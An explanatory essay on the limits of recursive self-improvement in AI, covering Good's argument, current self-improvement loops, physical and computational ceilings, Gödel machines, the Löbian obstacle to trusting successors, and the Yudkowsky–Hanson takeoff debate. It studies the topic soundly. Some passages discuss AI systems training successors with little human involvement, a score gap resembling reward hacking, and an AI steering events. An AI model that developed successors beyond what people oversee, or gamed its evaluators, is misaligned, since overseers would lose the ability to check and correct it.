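# Limits to recursive self-improvement in AI: theoretical ceilings and practical ones

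## What recursive self-improvement is, and what would count as a limit to it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do that work better. The idea dates from the 1960s, but AI companies now hand a growing share of their own research to AI systems, so how far and how fast the process could run has become a practical question. Researchers disagree about the answer, partly because they use "recursive self-improvement" for several processes and "limit" for several kinds of obstacle.

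### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

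The argument covers a single step, from a machine that beats people at everything to a machine that is better still, but an explosion needs many steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the implied chain, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. Whether that chain produces an explosion depends on the size of the gains. If every successor adds half as much as the one before it, the total gain from an endless line of successors is only twice the first gain. It also depends on how much of the work is thinking. Greater intelligence does not by itself supply the factory a chip designer needs, or the computers a researcher needs to test an idea for training a model.

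Good imagined a machine already superior to everyone, but current definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much AI must be able to do. Ord applies the term to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Ord and Anthropic could therefore agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. The study of limits should focus on feedback, meaning whether a better AI system makes the next one arrive sooner or turn out better than it otherwise would.

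### One turn of the loop

In a present-day AI company, a turn of the loop starts with a proposal, such as a different mix of training data or a new rule for updating the network. Researchers or AI agents (systems that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor) test the proposal in experiments, usually on models much smaller than the one they care about, because a full-scale run is too expensive for an untested idea. An evaluator then judges the results. The evaluator is whatever decides that one output, model or research result is better than another, and it may be a proof checker, a test suite, a second model that has learned to give scores, or a person. The company uses the proposals that pass to train a new model, then puts that model to work on the next round of proposals.

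The return to the beginning makes the process recursive, and much of the work called recursive self-improvement lacks it. Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. A chess program can get better through a thousand rounds of training without getting better at designing chess programs. In Wen's reading, existing studies show systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but they do not yet show improvement that reliably accelerates.

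A system named A-Evolve-Training gives an idea of how much of a turn AI can already carry out. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a separate survey of 1,250 papers, regard it as the closest published system to a closed loop. It ran post-training, the stage that shapes a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, for a model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the scores and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed eighth of roughly 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its internal development score was reaching record highs while the external score was not improving, and it began to count a high internal score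 against a candidate. However, people had set the objective and the range of changes it could make. The leaderboard result is also not evidence that the trained model would run the next campaign better than the system that trained it.

At the end of 2026, people still choose the problems, decide whether to believe results and stop unproductive work, and Anthropic reports that human review of AI-written code has become a bottleneck. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but the company still describes humans as central to AI development. Even with people in these roles, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, according to an estimate from the evaluation group METR summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

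### Four loops that share a name

Most published work on "self-improvement" is about something smaller than building a successor. Only 139 of the 1,250 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues deal with AI systems that do research.

The simplest self-improvement loop is a system revising its own answer. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a language model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. The model itself doesn't change, so the gain disappears when the task ends. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) says this kind of revision "leaves nothing behind".

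Other systems keep the model fixed and rewrite the software around it, called the harness, which consists of instructions, tools, memory and control code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, keeps an archive of modifications to its own code and tests them on programming benchmarks. Such changes last and can accumulate, but the model itself doesn't change.

Training a model on data it generated does change the model. In STaR, the model writes out its reasoning on many problems, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, as checked against known answers. The cycle then repeats, but the training procedure stays the same.

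When AI systems do the research for a new model, they change the recipe for building it. Google's AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs and scores them automatically, found faster code for multiplying matrices and better ways to schedule work in data centres, and Google used both in the infrastructure on which it develops AI. This kind of loop is the closest to what Good had in mind, but it also has the least evidence, because companies do the most advanced work and outsiders learn only what the companies publish.

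A finding about one of these loops need not hold for another. Chen and colleagues recount an influential negative result: without outside feedback, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning, and trying to do so can make their answers worse. This counts against a loop of pure revision, but it doesn't settle whether a loop that runs experiments can work, because every run provides outside feedback. Loops also differ in how much compute they need. A comparison of 34 ways to use extra compute on an answer found a best gain of 7.1 points over plain step-by-step reasoning, for roughly twenty times the compute. That is a lot of compute for a better answer, but it is a poor guide to the compute needed to find a better training algorithm, which would save compute on every later run.

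Success in one area, like failure, does not necessarily carry over to others. *MetaRSI / RSI2* reports that 69% of its 45 systems improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that training on checkable answers has made models much better at mathematics and code, but argues that this does not show they are advancing in the other ways self-improvement would require. A result in the survey by Chen and colleagues gives his argument some support. Agents can load "skills", which are written procedures that come with code. Human-written skills raised the agents' success rate on one benchmark by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models gave no measurable gain. Following a good procedure and writing one were therefore separate abilities, even within the same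 set of tasks. Later work has begun to close that gap, so the result is better evidence that such gaps can occur than that they last.

### Ceilings and rate limits

A theoretical ceiling is a level of capability that no system can pass, given the laws of physics, computation or logic. Landauer's limit, for example, is the minimum energy that physics requires an ordinary, irreversible computation to use when it erases a bit of information. A given supply of electricity can therefore power only a limited number of erasures, however well the hardware is designed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that chip technology could improve about a millionfold before approaching this limit, and that reversible computing could conceivably go further. Landauer's limit alone doesn't determine how capable an AI can be, because that also depends on how much energy is available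 and how well the software uses each operation.

A practical ceiling is a level at which a particular improvement process stalls even though better systems are possible. For example, suppose a system keeps rewriting a program and accepts a new version only if it passes more tests than the old one. Once a version passes every test, the system can't accept another, even one that fixes faults the tests miss, until someone writes harder tests.

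A rate limit restricts how fast capability can rise, but not how high. Forethought estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months. If every generation needs a new training run of that length, there can be at most four generations a year, no matter how good the ideas are. Ord calls the time one full cycle of improvement takes the "generation time" and treats it separately from any upper limit on capability. Generations could take less than three months, because fine-tuning an existing model is much faster and AI systems could find ways to shorten the longer runs.

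A ceiling and a rate limit can be hard to tell apart from outside. If capability has been flat for half a year, the process may have stalled, or the next generation may be slow to arrive. The same shortage can also act as either one. Compute is a rate limit when the supply of chips grows slowly, but it becomes a practical ceiling if the supply stops growing while each discovery takes more experiments than the last, because research may then almost stop well short of what is possible.

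Anthropic's sketch of a future in which progress stalls includes both kinds of limit. More data and compute might be unable to produce great research judgement, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea. Or chip factories and power grids might fail to keep pace. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Ord notes, the early part of an S-shaped curve can look almost exactly like an exponential, even though the curve later levels off.

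### What the positions disagree about

An evaluator can be reliable on familiar cases and unreliable on new ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model or evaluator was trained and tested on and the cases it now receives. For example, a scoring model trained on school essays faces distribution shift when it has to grade research papers. Self-improvement tends to produce such shifts, because each successor that is really better will produce work unlike its predecessor's.

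Researchers often compare progress from better software with progress from more hardware by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A method that reaches the same result with half the computing doubles effective compute on the same hardware. Forethought estimates that a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a jump in capability like the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. This conversion assumes that the recent relation between compute and capability will continue, which some of those who argue for limits deny.

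Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. This is separate from when AI reaches human level. A takeoff could start late and be over in months, or start soon and last for decades.

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks improvement could go on forever. In some models, capability rises to infinity at a fixed date, but Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes this will happen, and people who use these models expect the equations to stop fitting reality before then. Researchers disagree about what happens before that point. Some think improvement can go far and fast because the physical ceilings are many orders of magnitude away and no nearer obstacle is strong enough to hold it back. Others think much nearer obstacles could limit it. Some of them argue that a system cannot keep improving from its own output, or that improvement can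 go only as far as the evaluator is right. Others expect that gains on small models and familiar tasks won't carry over to larger scales and new tasks, or that compute will run short while discoveries get harder to make.

These views can be combined, and a single loop might meet several of the obstacles one after another. Confidence in each view also varies. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with some stress on "probably". The positions differ on which limit binds first and at what level of capability. That level might be a little short of the best human researchers, in which case AI research would still depend on people, or it might be far beyond them.

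## Limits set by physics, computation and logic

A theoretical ceiling holds whatever method a system uses to improve itself. Some are quantities, such as a minimum energy per operation, so researchers can calculate how far today's machines are from them. Others are theorems about what no program can do. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed self-improving software and analysed how such limits on computation restrict recursive self-improvement. Most of the theorems restrict people as much as machines, and some of the numerical limits leave much more room for improvement than others.

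### Energy per operation

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat when it erases a bit of information. Erasure leaves the memory in one fixed state, whichever of two states it was in before. The laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one, so the record of the old value must end up somewhere else. It goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The least possible heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2016 physicists came close to this minimum when they flipped a nanoscale magnet using 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The exact minimum applies only to an infinitely slow erasure, and a faster one releases more heat.

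Commercial chips use far more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and at 1.4 × 10²¹ in the coarser 4-bit arithmetic that it offers for training. Dividing the site's power by these rates gives about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation and 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a 4-bit one. These are peak rates, so the actual energy per useful operation is higher. Even at the peak rate, a 4-bit operation uses as much energy as 25 million erasures at Landauer's minimum.

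That ratio overstates the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the most careful estimate for CMOS, the transistor technology used in practically all current chips. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. This gives a minimum of 30 switches, and control logic and other overheads could raise it to 3,000. Each switch must also use more energy than Landauer's minimum, because at that energy random thermal motion would keep corrupting the stored bit. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

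Charging a chip's wires probably uses more energy than switching its transistors. The energy this takes per operation is C × L × N × V², where C is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. Shrinking the transistors shortens the wires, but the capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Voltage can't fall far either, because below roughly 0.1 volts the difference between "on" and "off" becomes too small for complex circuits. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values for all these quantities from their plausible ranges and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.

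| What the minimum includes | Joules per 4-bit operation | Room left below the Rubin figure |
|---|---|---|
| One erased bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 25 million times |
| 30 to 3,000 erased bits | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8,000 to 800,000 times |
| 30 to 3,000 reliable transistor switches | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 24 to 80,000 times |
| Switches and wires, central estimate | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 340 times |

Forethought's figure of a millionfold improvement, mentioned earlier, is close to the result under the most generous assumption in this table, which is 30 erasures per operation with no allowance for noise or wires. Ho and colleagues compared their limit with an older NVIDIA chip, the H100, at 16-bit precision, and found room for a 207-fold gain, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the best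 chips have doubled their efficiency about every two years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about sixteen years, though AI systems that speed up chip design could reach the limit sooner.

This would be a practical ceiling in the sense defined earlier, because better machines are possible outside CMOS. Ho and colleagues left out optical connections, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing. Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Landauer's argument applies only to operations that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation without such operations. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards and recovers the energy it put in. Some energy is still lost, because a machine that corrects its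 errors has to erase the record of them. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones, but using the technique in a full processor would require a substantial redesign.

Forethought counts a thousandfold gain as one jump in capability from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that conversion, if the supply of electricity were fixed, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would yield about three-quarters of such a jump, and a millionfold gain would yield two. More efficient hardware therefore could not sustain a long explosion by itself. The rest would have to come from better algorithms or more power stations, and Landauer's limit does little to constrain either. The limit does set a minimum price for computing. In 2023, the electricity to run an H100 for five years cost about $3,000, compared with $30,000 for the chip, but even if AI made chips very cheap, the electricity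 would still have to be paid for.

### Matter, energy and the speed of light

Physics also limits the speed of computation. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's equation E = mc² with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle. Lloyd reached a similar number with a sounder argument. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A logical operation is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among parallel circuits doesn't raise this limit, because each circuit runs proportionally slower. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules,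 went into computing, the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Nobody is likely to build that machine. All its matter would have to turn into energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, and Lloyd calculates that removing its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He also gives a lower figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site performs 1.4 × 10²¹ four-bit operations a second. Even if each of those counts as a thousand operations on single bits, the kilogram would be about 7 × 10¹⁵ times faster. Physicists have since described schemes in which a step of computation needs arbitrarily little energy, so Lloyd's limit may not be final either, but it is too remote to matter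 for any system that people now know how to design.

The speed of light matters much sooner. During one clock cycle of an H100, light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres. It needs about 1,800 cycles to cross a data centre 300 metres wide, and more than 100 million to reach the far side of the Earth. Faster processors do more work before they can receive signals from one another. In Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, a bit could flip ten billion times while a signal crossed ten centimetres.

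How much signal delay slows computation depends on the work. Thousands of separate experiments can run in different buildings without slowing down. A long chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the last has to stay in a small space to run quickly, and adding computers elsewhere won't speed it up. On the largest scale, light speed also limits how quickly a civilisation can gather new resources. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that the solar system has only one star, and that expansion beyond it would be slow, growing at best with the cube of time.

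### What no program can compute

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would therefore be wrong. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. In particular, no general procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary rewrite of an AI system will behave better.

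This rules out a general method for judging every possible rewrite correctly, but a self-improving system doesn't need one, because it can choose which rewrites to consider. It can skip any rewrite it doesn't understand, and it can replace a question that no general method can answer with a more limited one. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, but running a program for a minute shows whether it finishes within that minute. Turing's theorem has applied to human programmers since the first computers, and they have still been able to improve software.

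In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a mathematical ideal of the best possible agent for learning about an unknown world and acting in it. At every step, AIXI considers all the programs that could have produced its observations so far. It gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each additional bit of length, and then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs produce the observations and which run forever without an answer. Hutter also gave a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, but each additional bit of length doubles the work. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters. NVIDIA's site would need 29 years to perform a single operation on each of them.

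AIXI, which is sometimes cited as a ceiling, is uncomputable. A computer can only approximate it, so no computable agent matches it everywhere. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster. Such results rule out finding one perfect algorithm, but they don't set a level at which improvement has to stop.

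According to Ord, even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game that is stacked against it, and might face "intractable prediction problems in chaotic or agentic domains". A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by ten doublings, or twenty days. Greater intelligence can find better instruments and equations, but each further thousandfold gain in precision adds only another twenty days. An AI system could therefore be far better than people at most things but only modestly better at forecasts of this kind. It might do better by steering events than by predicting them, if it has the means.

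### Hard problems and McDermott's objection

A problem may be solvable in principle and still take too long to solve. Computer scientists call a problem easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, and the class of such problems is P. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check in the same sense. Scheduling and route planning are typical examples. It is easy to check that a proposed route visits every city within a given distance, but finding such a route may mean searching through an enormous number of them. As of December 2026 nobody had proved that P and NP differ, but most experts believe they do, which would mean that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast general method of solution.

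On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check line by line, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even approximate answers are hard to improve. One such problem is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method known since the 1990s is guaranteed to achieve about 87.8% of the maximum. Given the conjecture, guaranteeing anything better is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, no future AI system will find a fast method that guarantees more than about 87.8% of the maximum on every network.

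Because these results are about what is possible "on every network", they concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a problem. The instances that people care about are often much easier. By 2006 a program called Concorde had found a shortest possible tour through 85,900 points, although finding shortest tours is as hard in the worst case as anything in NP. Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of a given length is equally hard in the worst case, but an AI system found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had failed to prove for two decades.

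Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, made the most direct attempt to use complexity theory to argue against an intelligence explosion. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers reasoned that the first AI to match people will soon lead to better ones if its makers built it by an "extendible method", one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Directly copying a human brain might not be extendible, since a perfect copy leaves nothing to refine, but most ways of building AI probably would be. McDermott replied in 2012 that no extendible method exists if P differs from NP.

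His argument depends on his definition of "extendible". The program at each stage of improvement must solve, in a reasonable time, every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes within NP, and that size must grow from stage to stage. If such a method existed, anyone could solve a large problem by running the improvements until they produced a program that could handle problems of that size, then using that program. The whole procedure would be fast, so P would equal NP. If P does not equal NP, the series of improvements must fail at some stage.

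In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agree with McDermott that P probably differs from NP, but they think he demands far more of the series than an intelligence explosion requires. A program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who don't solve the hardest cases of these problems quickly either. This reply to McDermott seems decisive, because a system could reach that level by getting better at typical cases, finding good approximations, or choosing easier problems that serve the same purpose.

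A weaker form of McDermott's worry still holds. If some part of AI research requires a search that needs twice as much computation for each extra step, then a millionfold increase in computing power lengthens the search by only twenty steps, by the same arithmetic as in the forecasting example. Complexity theory can't show how much of AI research is like that, because no one has described AI research as a formal problem. Researchers have to measure whether its returns diminish this quickly.

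### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

Logic matters when a system has to decide whether to accept a change to itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets the strictest rule for this decision. It presents a design, the Gödel machine, for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. No one has built a full version.

The machine starts with two parts. One interacts with the outside world using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, which is typically its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. Computing time counts against utility. The searcher generates candidate rewrites and attempted proofs until it finds a proof that making a particular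 rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace all of its code, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber argues that such a rewrite is the best available, not just a local improvement. If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that the current rewrite beats leaving the code alone therefore also proves that waiting isn't worth it. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial search method.

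Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Schmidhuber points out that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power would therefore have to ignore any improvement whose value it couldn't prove, and that one can construct environments in which it would never prove anything useful. A machine with limited resources would also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber doesn't think this should worry anyone, because he expects people to do little better where no proof of a rewrite's value exists.

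This last claim is hard to accept. AI researchers routinely adopt new training methods because they worked when tried, without a proof that they will help. In most cases nobody would know how to begin a proof, because no one has axioms describing how a network with billions of parameters will respond to training and how the world will respond to the network. Without such axioms, a Gödel machine built today would be unable to justify most changes to itself, and Gödel's theorem is a minor obstacle by comparison.

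### Why a system cannot prove its successor trustworthy

Even with good axioms, a system that requires proof runs into trouble when it designs a successor. The LessWrong forum's entry on *tiling agents* uses the phrase "tiling itself" for an agent that makes similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The first agent needs to know that the later ones will keep to its goals. It can't check their decisions in advance, because a successor that made only decisions the original could foresee would hardly be an improvement, so it has to approve of the successor's reasoning in general. A paper by Fallenstein and Soares, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New report*, calls this difficulty Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

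Suppose that the original agent acts only when it can prove in some formal system T that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The obvious argument for building it goes like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action that the successor takes will be safe.

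Step 2 causes the problem, because the original agent also reasons in T and would have to prove step 2 there. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any statement S, if T proves "if S is provable in T, then S is true", then T already proves S itself. The agent therefore cannot establish that a proof of "this action is safe" would be reliable unless it can already prove that action safe without the successor's help. The argument fails for all other actions, which are the reason for building a successor. If T proved step 2 for every statement, including false ones such as "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

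The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S". Assume that T proves "if S is provable, then S", and suppose that L is provable. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable, and by the assumption S is true. That is what L means, and T can carry out this whole argument, so T proves L. It therefore also proves that L is provable, and S follows.

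The agent can't justify, by its own standard, building a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* recounts that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle does not show that the successor is unsafe or reasons any worse than the agent.

### Partial repairs, and testing instead of proving

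One repair is to give the original agent a stronger system than its successor. An agent that uses T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true" can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only agents with systems weaker than T, so each generation has less logical strength than its parent, even though it is meant to be an improvement. An agent that starts a million levels above T allows for a million generations of successors, and the lost strength may hardly matter for most engineering purposes. Showing that the first agent's own system is reliable would still require a stronger system.

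Attempts to make the chain endless can also fail through what *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, on any day it likes. On the first day it proves that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it sees no harm in waiting. It reasons the same way every day after that and never presses the button. In the paper's formal model, simple approaches either allow this kind of mistake or block even obviously safe rewrites.

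The agent could also check only that its successor follows the same rule and will build only agents that do the same, without proving that the successor's conclusions are true. Löb's theorem does not prevent this. However, the line of agents can then never replace the logic it started with, and if the original rule was flawed, every successor inherits the flaw.

Using probabilities is another way to relax the standard. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Christiano and colleagues, showed that a system which assigns probabilities to statements can describe those probabilities to any precision short of exactness without contradiction. The proof showed that such an assignment exists but gave no way to compute it. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, supplied an algorithm that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical statements. In time,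 it treats its later beliefs as better informed than its present ones, which is close to what trust in a successor requires. However, the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything of interest, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no bound on when they take effect. The guarantees also cover only beliefs, so an agent could trust its successor's beliefs completely and still have reason to fear its goals.

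More recent work suggests that the task is broader than repairing one theorem. *Understanding Trust* argues that it is "not generally plausible that a desirable property tiles in isolation". For example, an agent that accepts being switched off will pass this trait on only if it also reasons correctly about what its successor will do and cares about the result. Those traits have to be passed on as well, so the whole design has to persist together.

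In practice, developers avoid the obstacle by testing. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, but developers can still run a successor and look at the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but relies on tests instead of proofs. So do related systems, including the one in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues. The paper reports that an agent's score on coding benchmarks can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Its method is inspired by the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants, and so takes into account a version's descendants as well as its own score.

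Testing gives less assurance than a proof, which would cover every case within its assumptions. Passing 3,000 independent trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that a successor's failure rate in similar cases is below one in a thousand. That is good enough for many purposes, but not for a system that will make millions of decisions, some in situations unlike the trials.

Proof and experiment can also be combined. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification, and suggests that progress in language models and software verification has made this idea worth revisiting. Such a proof can establish a much narrower property than overall benefit, such as that the new version never writes to a protected file. The people who install the proof checker vouch for its logic, so the system never has to prove that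 its own reasoning is sound. Experiments are still needed to determine whether the modification makes the system more capable.

### Systems near human level

None of the theorems sets a general limit at human level. The same limits apply to people, who can't solve the halting problem, forecast a chaotic system far ahead or find shortest routes quickly in the worst case, and who trust their students and colleagues without proving that they reason correctly. Since the limits don't block anything people can do, they don't block improvement around human level. They could keep a more advanced system from doing much better than people at a specific task, but only where the best human performance is already close to the limit, as in some board games where perfect play forces a draw.

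The physical limits lead to the same conclusion, with less certainty. A human brain uses about 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, though he gave a range of several orders of magnitude. At the efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin site, 20 watts could run about 3 × 10¹⁴ four-bit operations a second, about 30% of Carlsmith's figure. At the CMOS limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, the same power would allow 9 × 10¹⁶, about ninety times his figure. If Carlsmith is roughly right, even the nearest physical ceiling is well above the brain's efficiency. AI also doesn't strictly need to match the brain's efficiency, because it can use more power. At its peak rate, the whole site has the processing power of about 1.4 million brains by the same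 estimate, but nobody knows how to write software that uses it as well as a brain would.

These ceilings are more informative about the end point of recursive self-improvement than about its earlier stages. Even a system at the limits of intelligence would need to run experiments, be wrong about next year's weather and have to wait for signals to arrive. Ord observes that people who discuss recursive self-improvement sometimes assume it would continue until it reached those limits, and then picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The process could also stop much earlier. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another kind of algorithm could do with the same computing power. The available training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills, or the first AI in the series may have weaknesses that its successors never overcome. No theorem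 establishes how much any of these obstacles would limit improvement, so estimates of how far it can go depend on evidence about the systems people are building.

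## The view that improvement can run far and fast before any ceiling

If no theorem stops AI from improving past human level, the limit could be slightly above that level or very far above it. People who expect an intelligence explosion think it is very far above, and that AI systems could get much of the way there quickly. They used to argue for this mainly from evolution. More recently they have tried to measure how much AI software improves for a given amount of research.

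### The brain as the product of a slow search

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that physics limits intelligence somewhere, but saw no reason to expect that limit near the human level. He thought improvement could lead to a system as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Evolution has already produced an increase that large, from something like a mouse to a person, without anyone directing it.

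Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Natural selection is a poor way to search for designs. A useful mutation may need hundreds of generations to spread, every intermediate design has to survive and reproduce, and selection can't plan ahead or start again from a better idea. The resulting brain also has two constraints that engineers don't face: it has to fit through the birth canal, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, over two million times slower than light.

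Yudkowsky also took the fossil record as evidence about returns on cognitive reinvestment, his term for how much better a mind gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself. The human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and our ancestors' brains kept growing for most of the past two million years. He reasoned that this growth would have gradually stopped if each gain in intelligence had been far harder to evolve than the last, and concluded that returns had not been falling steeply over that period.

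The case that intelligence can exceed the human level is strong, but the fossils are weaker evidence about the returns on improving it. They record a single lineage, which we study because it led to us. Language and life in larger groups may have made extra intelligence more valuable to our ancestors, so brains could have kept growing even as each improvement became harder to find. Yudkowsky himself presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

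### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the subject with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might improve itself from an unremarkable level to an overwhelming one within weeks or less. Hanson replied that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements made by people and firms across the economy, and little of it from a few brilliant insights. He argued that a project that gets ahead in one respect still depends on everyone else for the rest, so it has to trade with them, and the gains spread. To outgrow the world on its own, an AI would have to reproduce a large part of what the world economy supplies.

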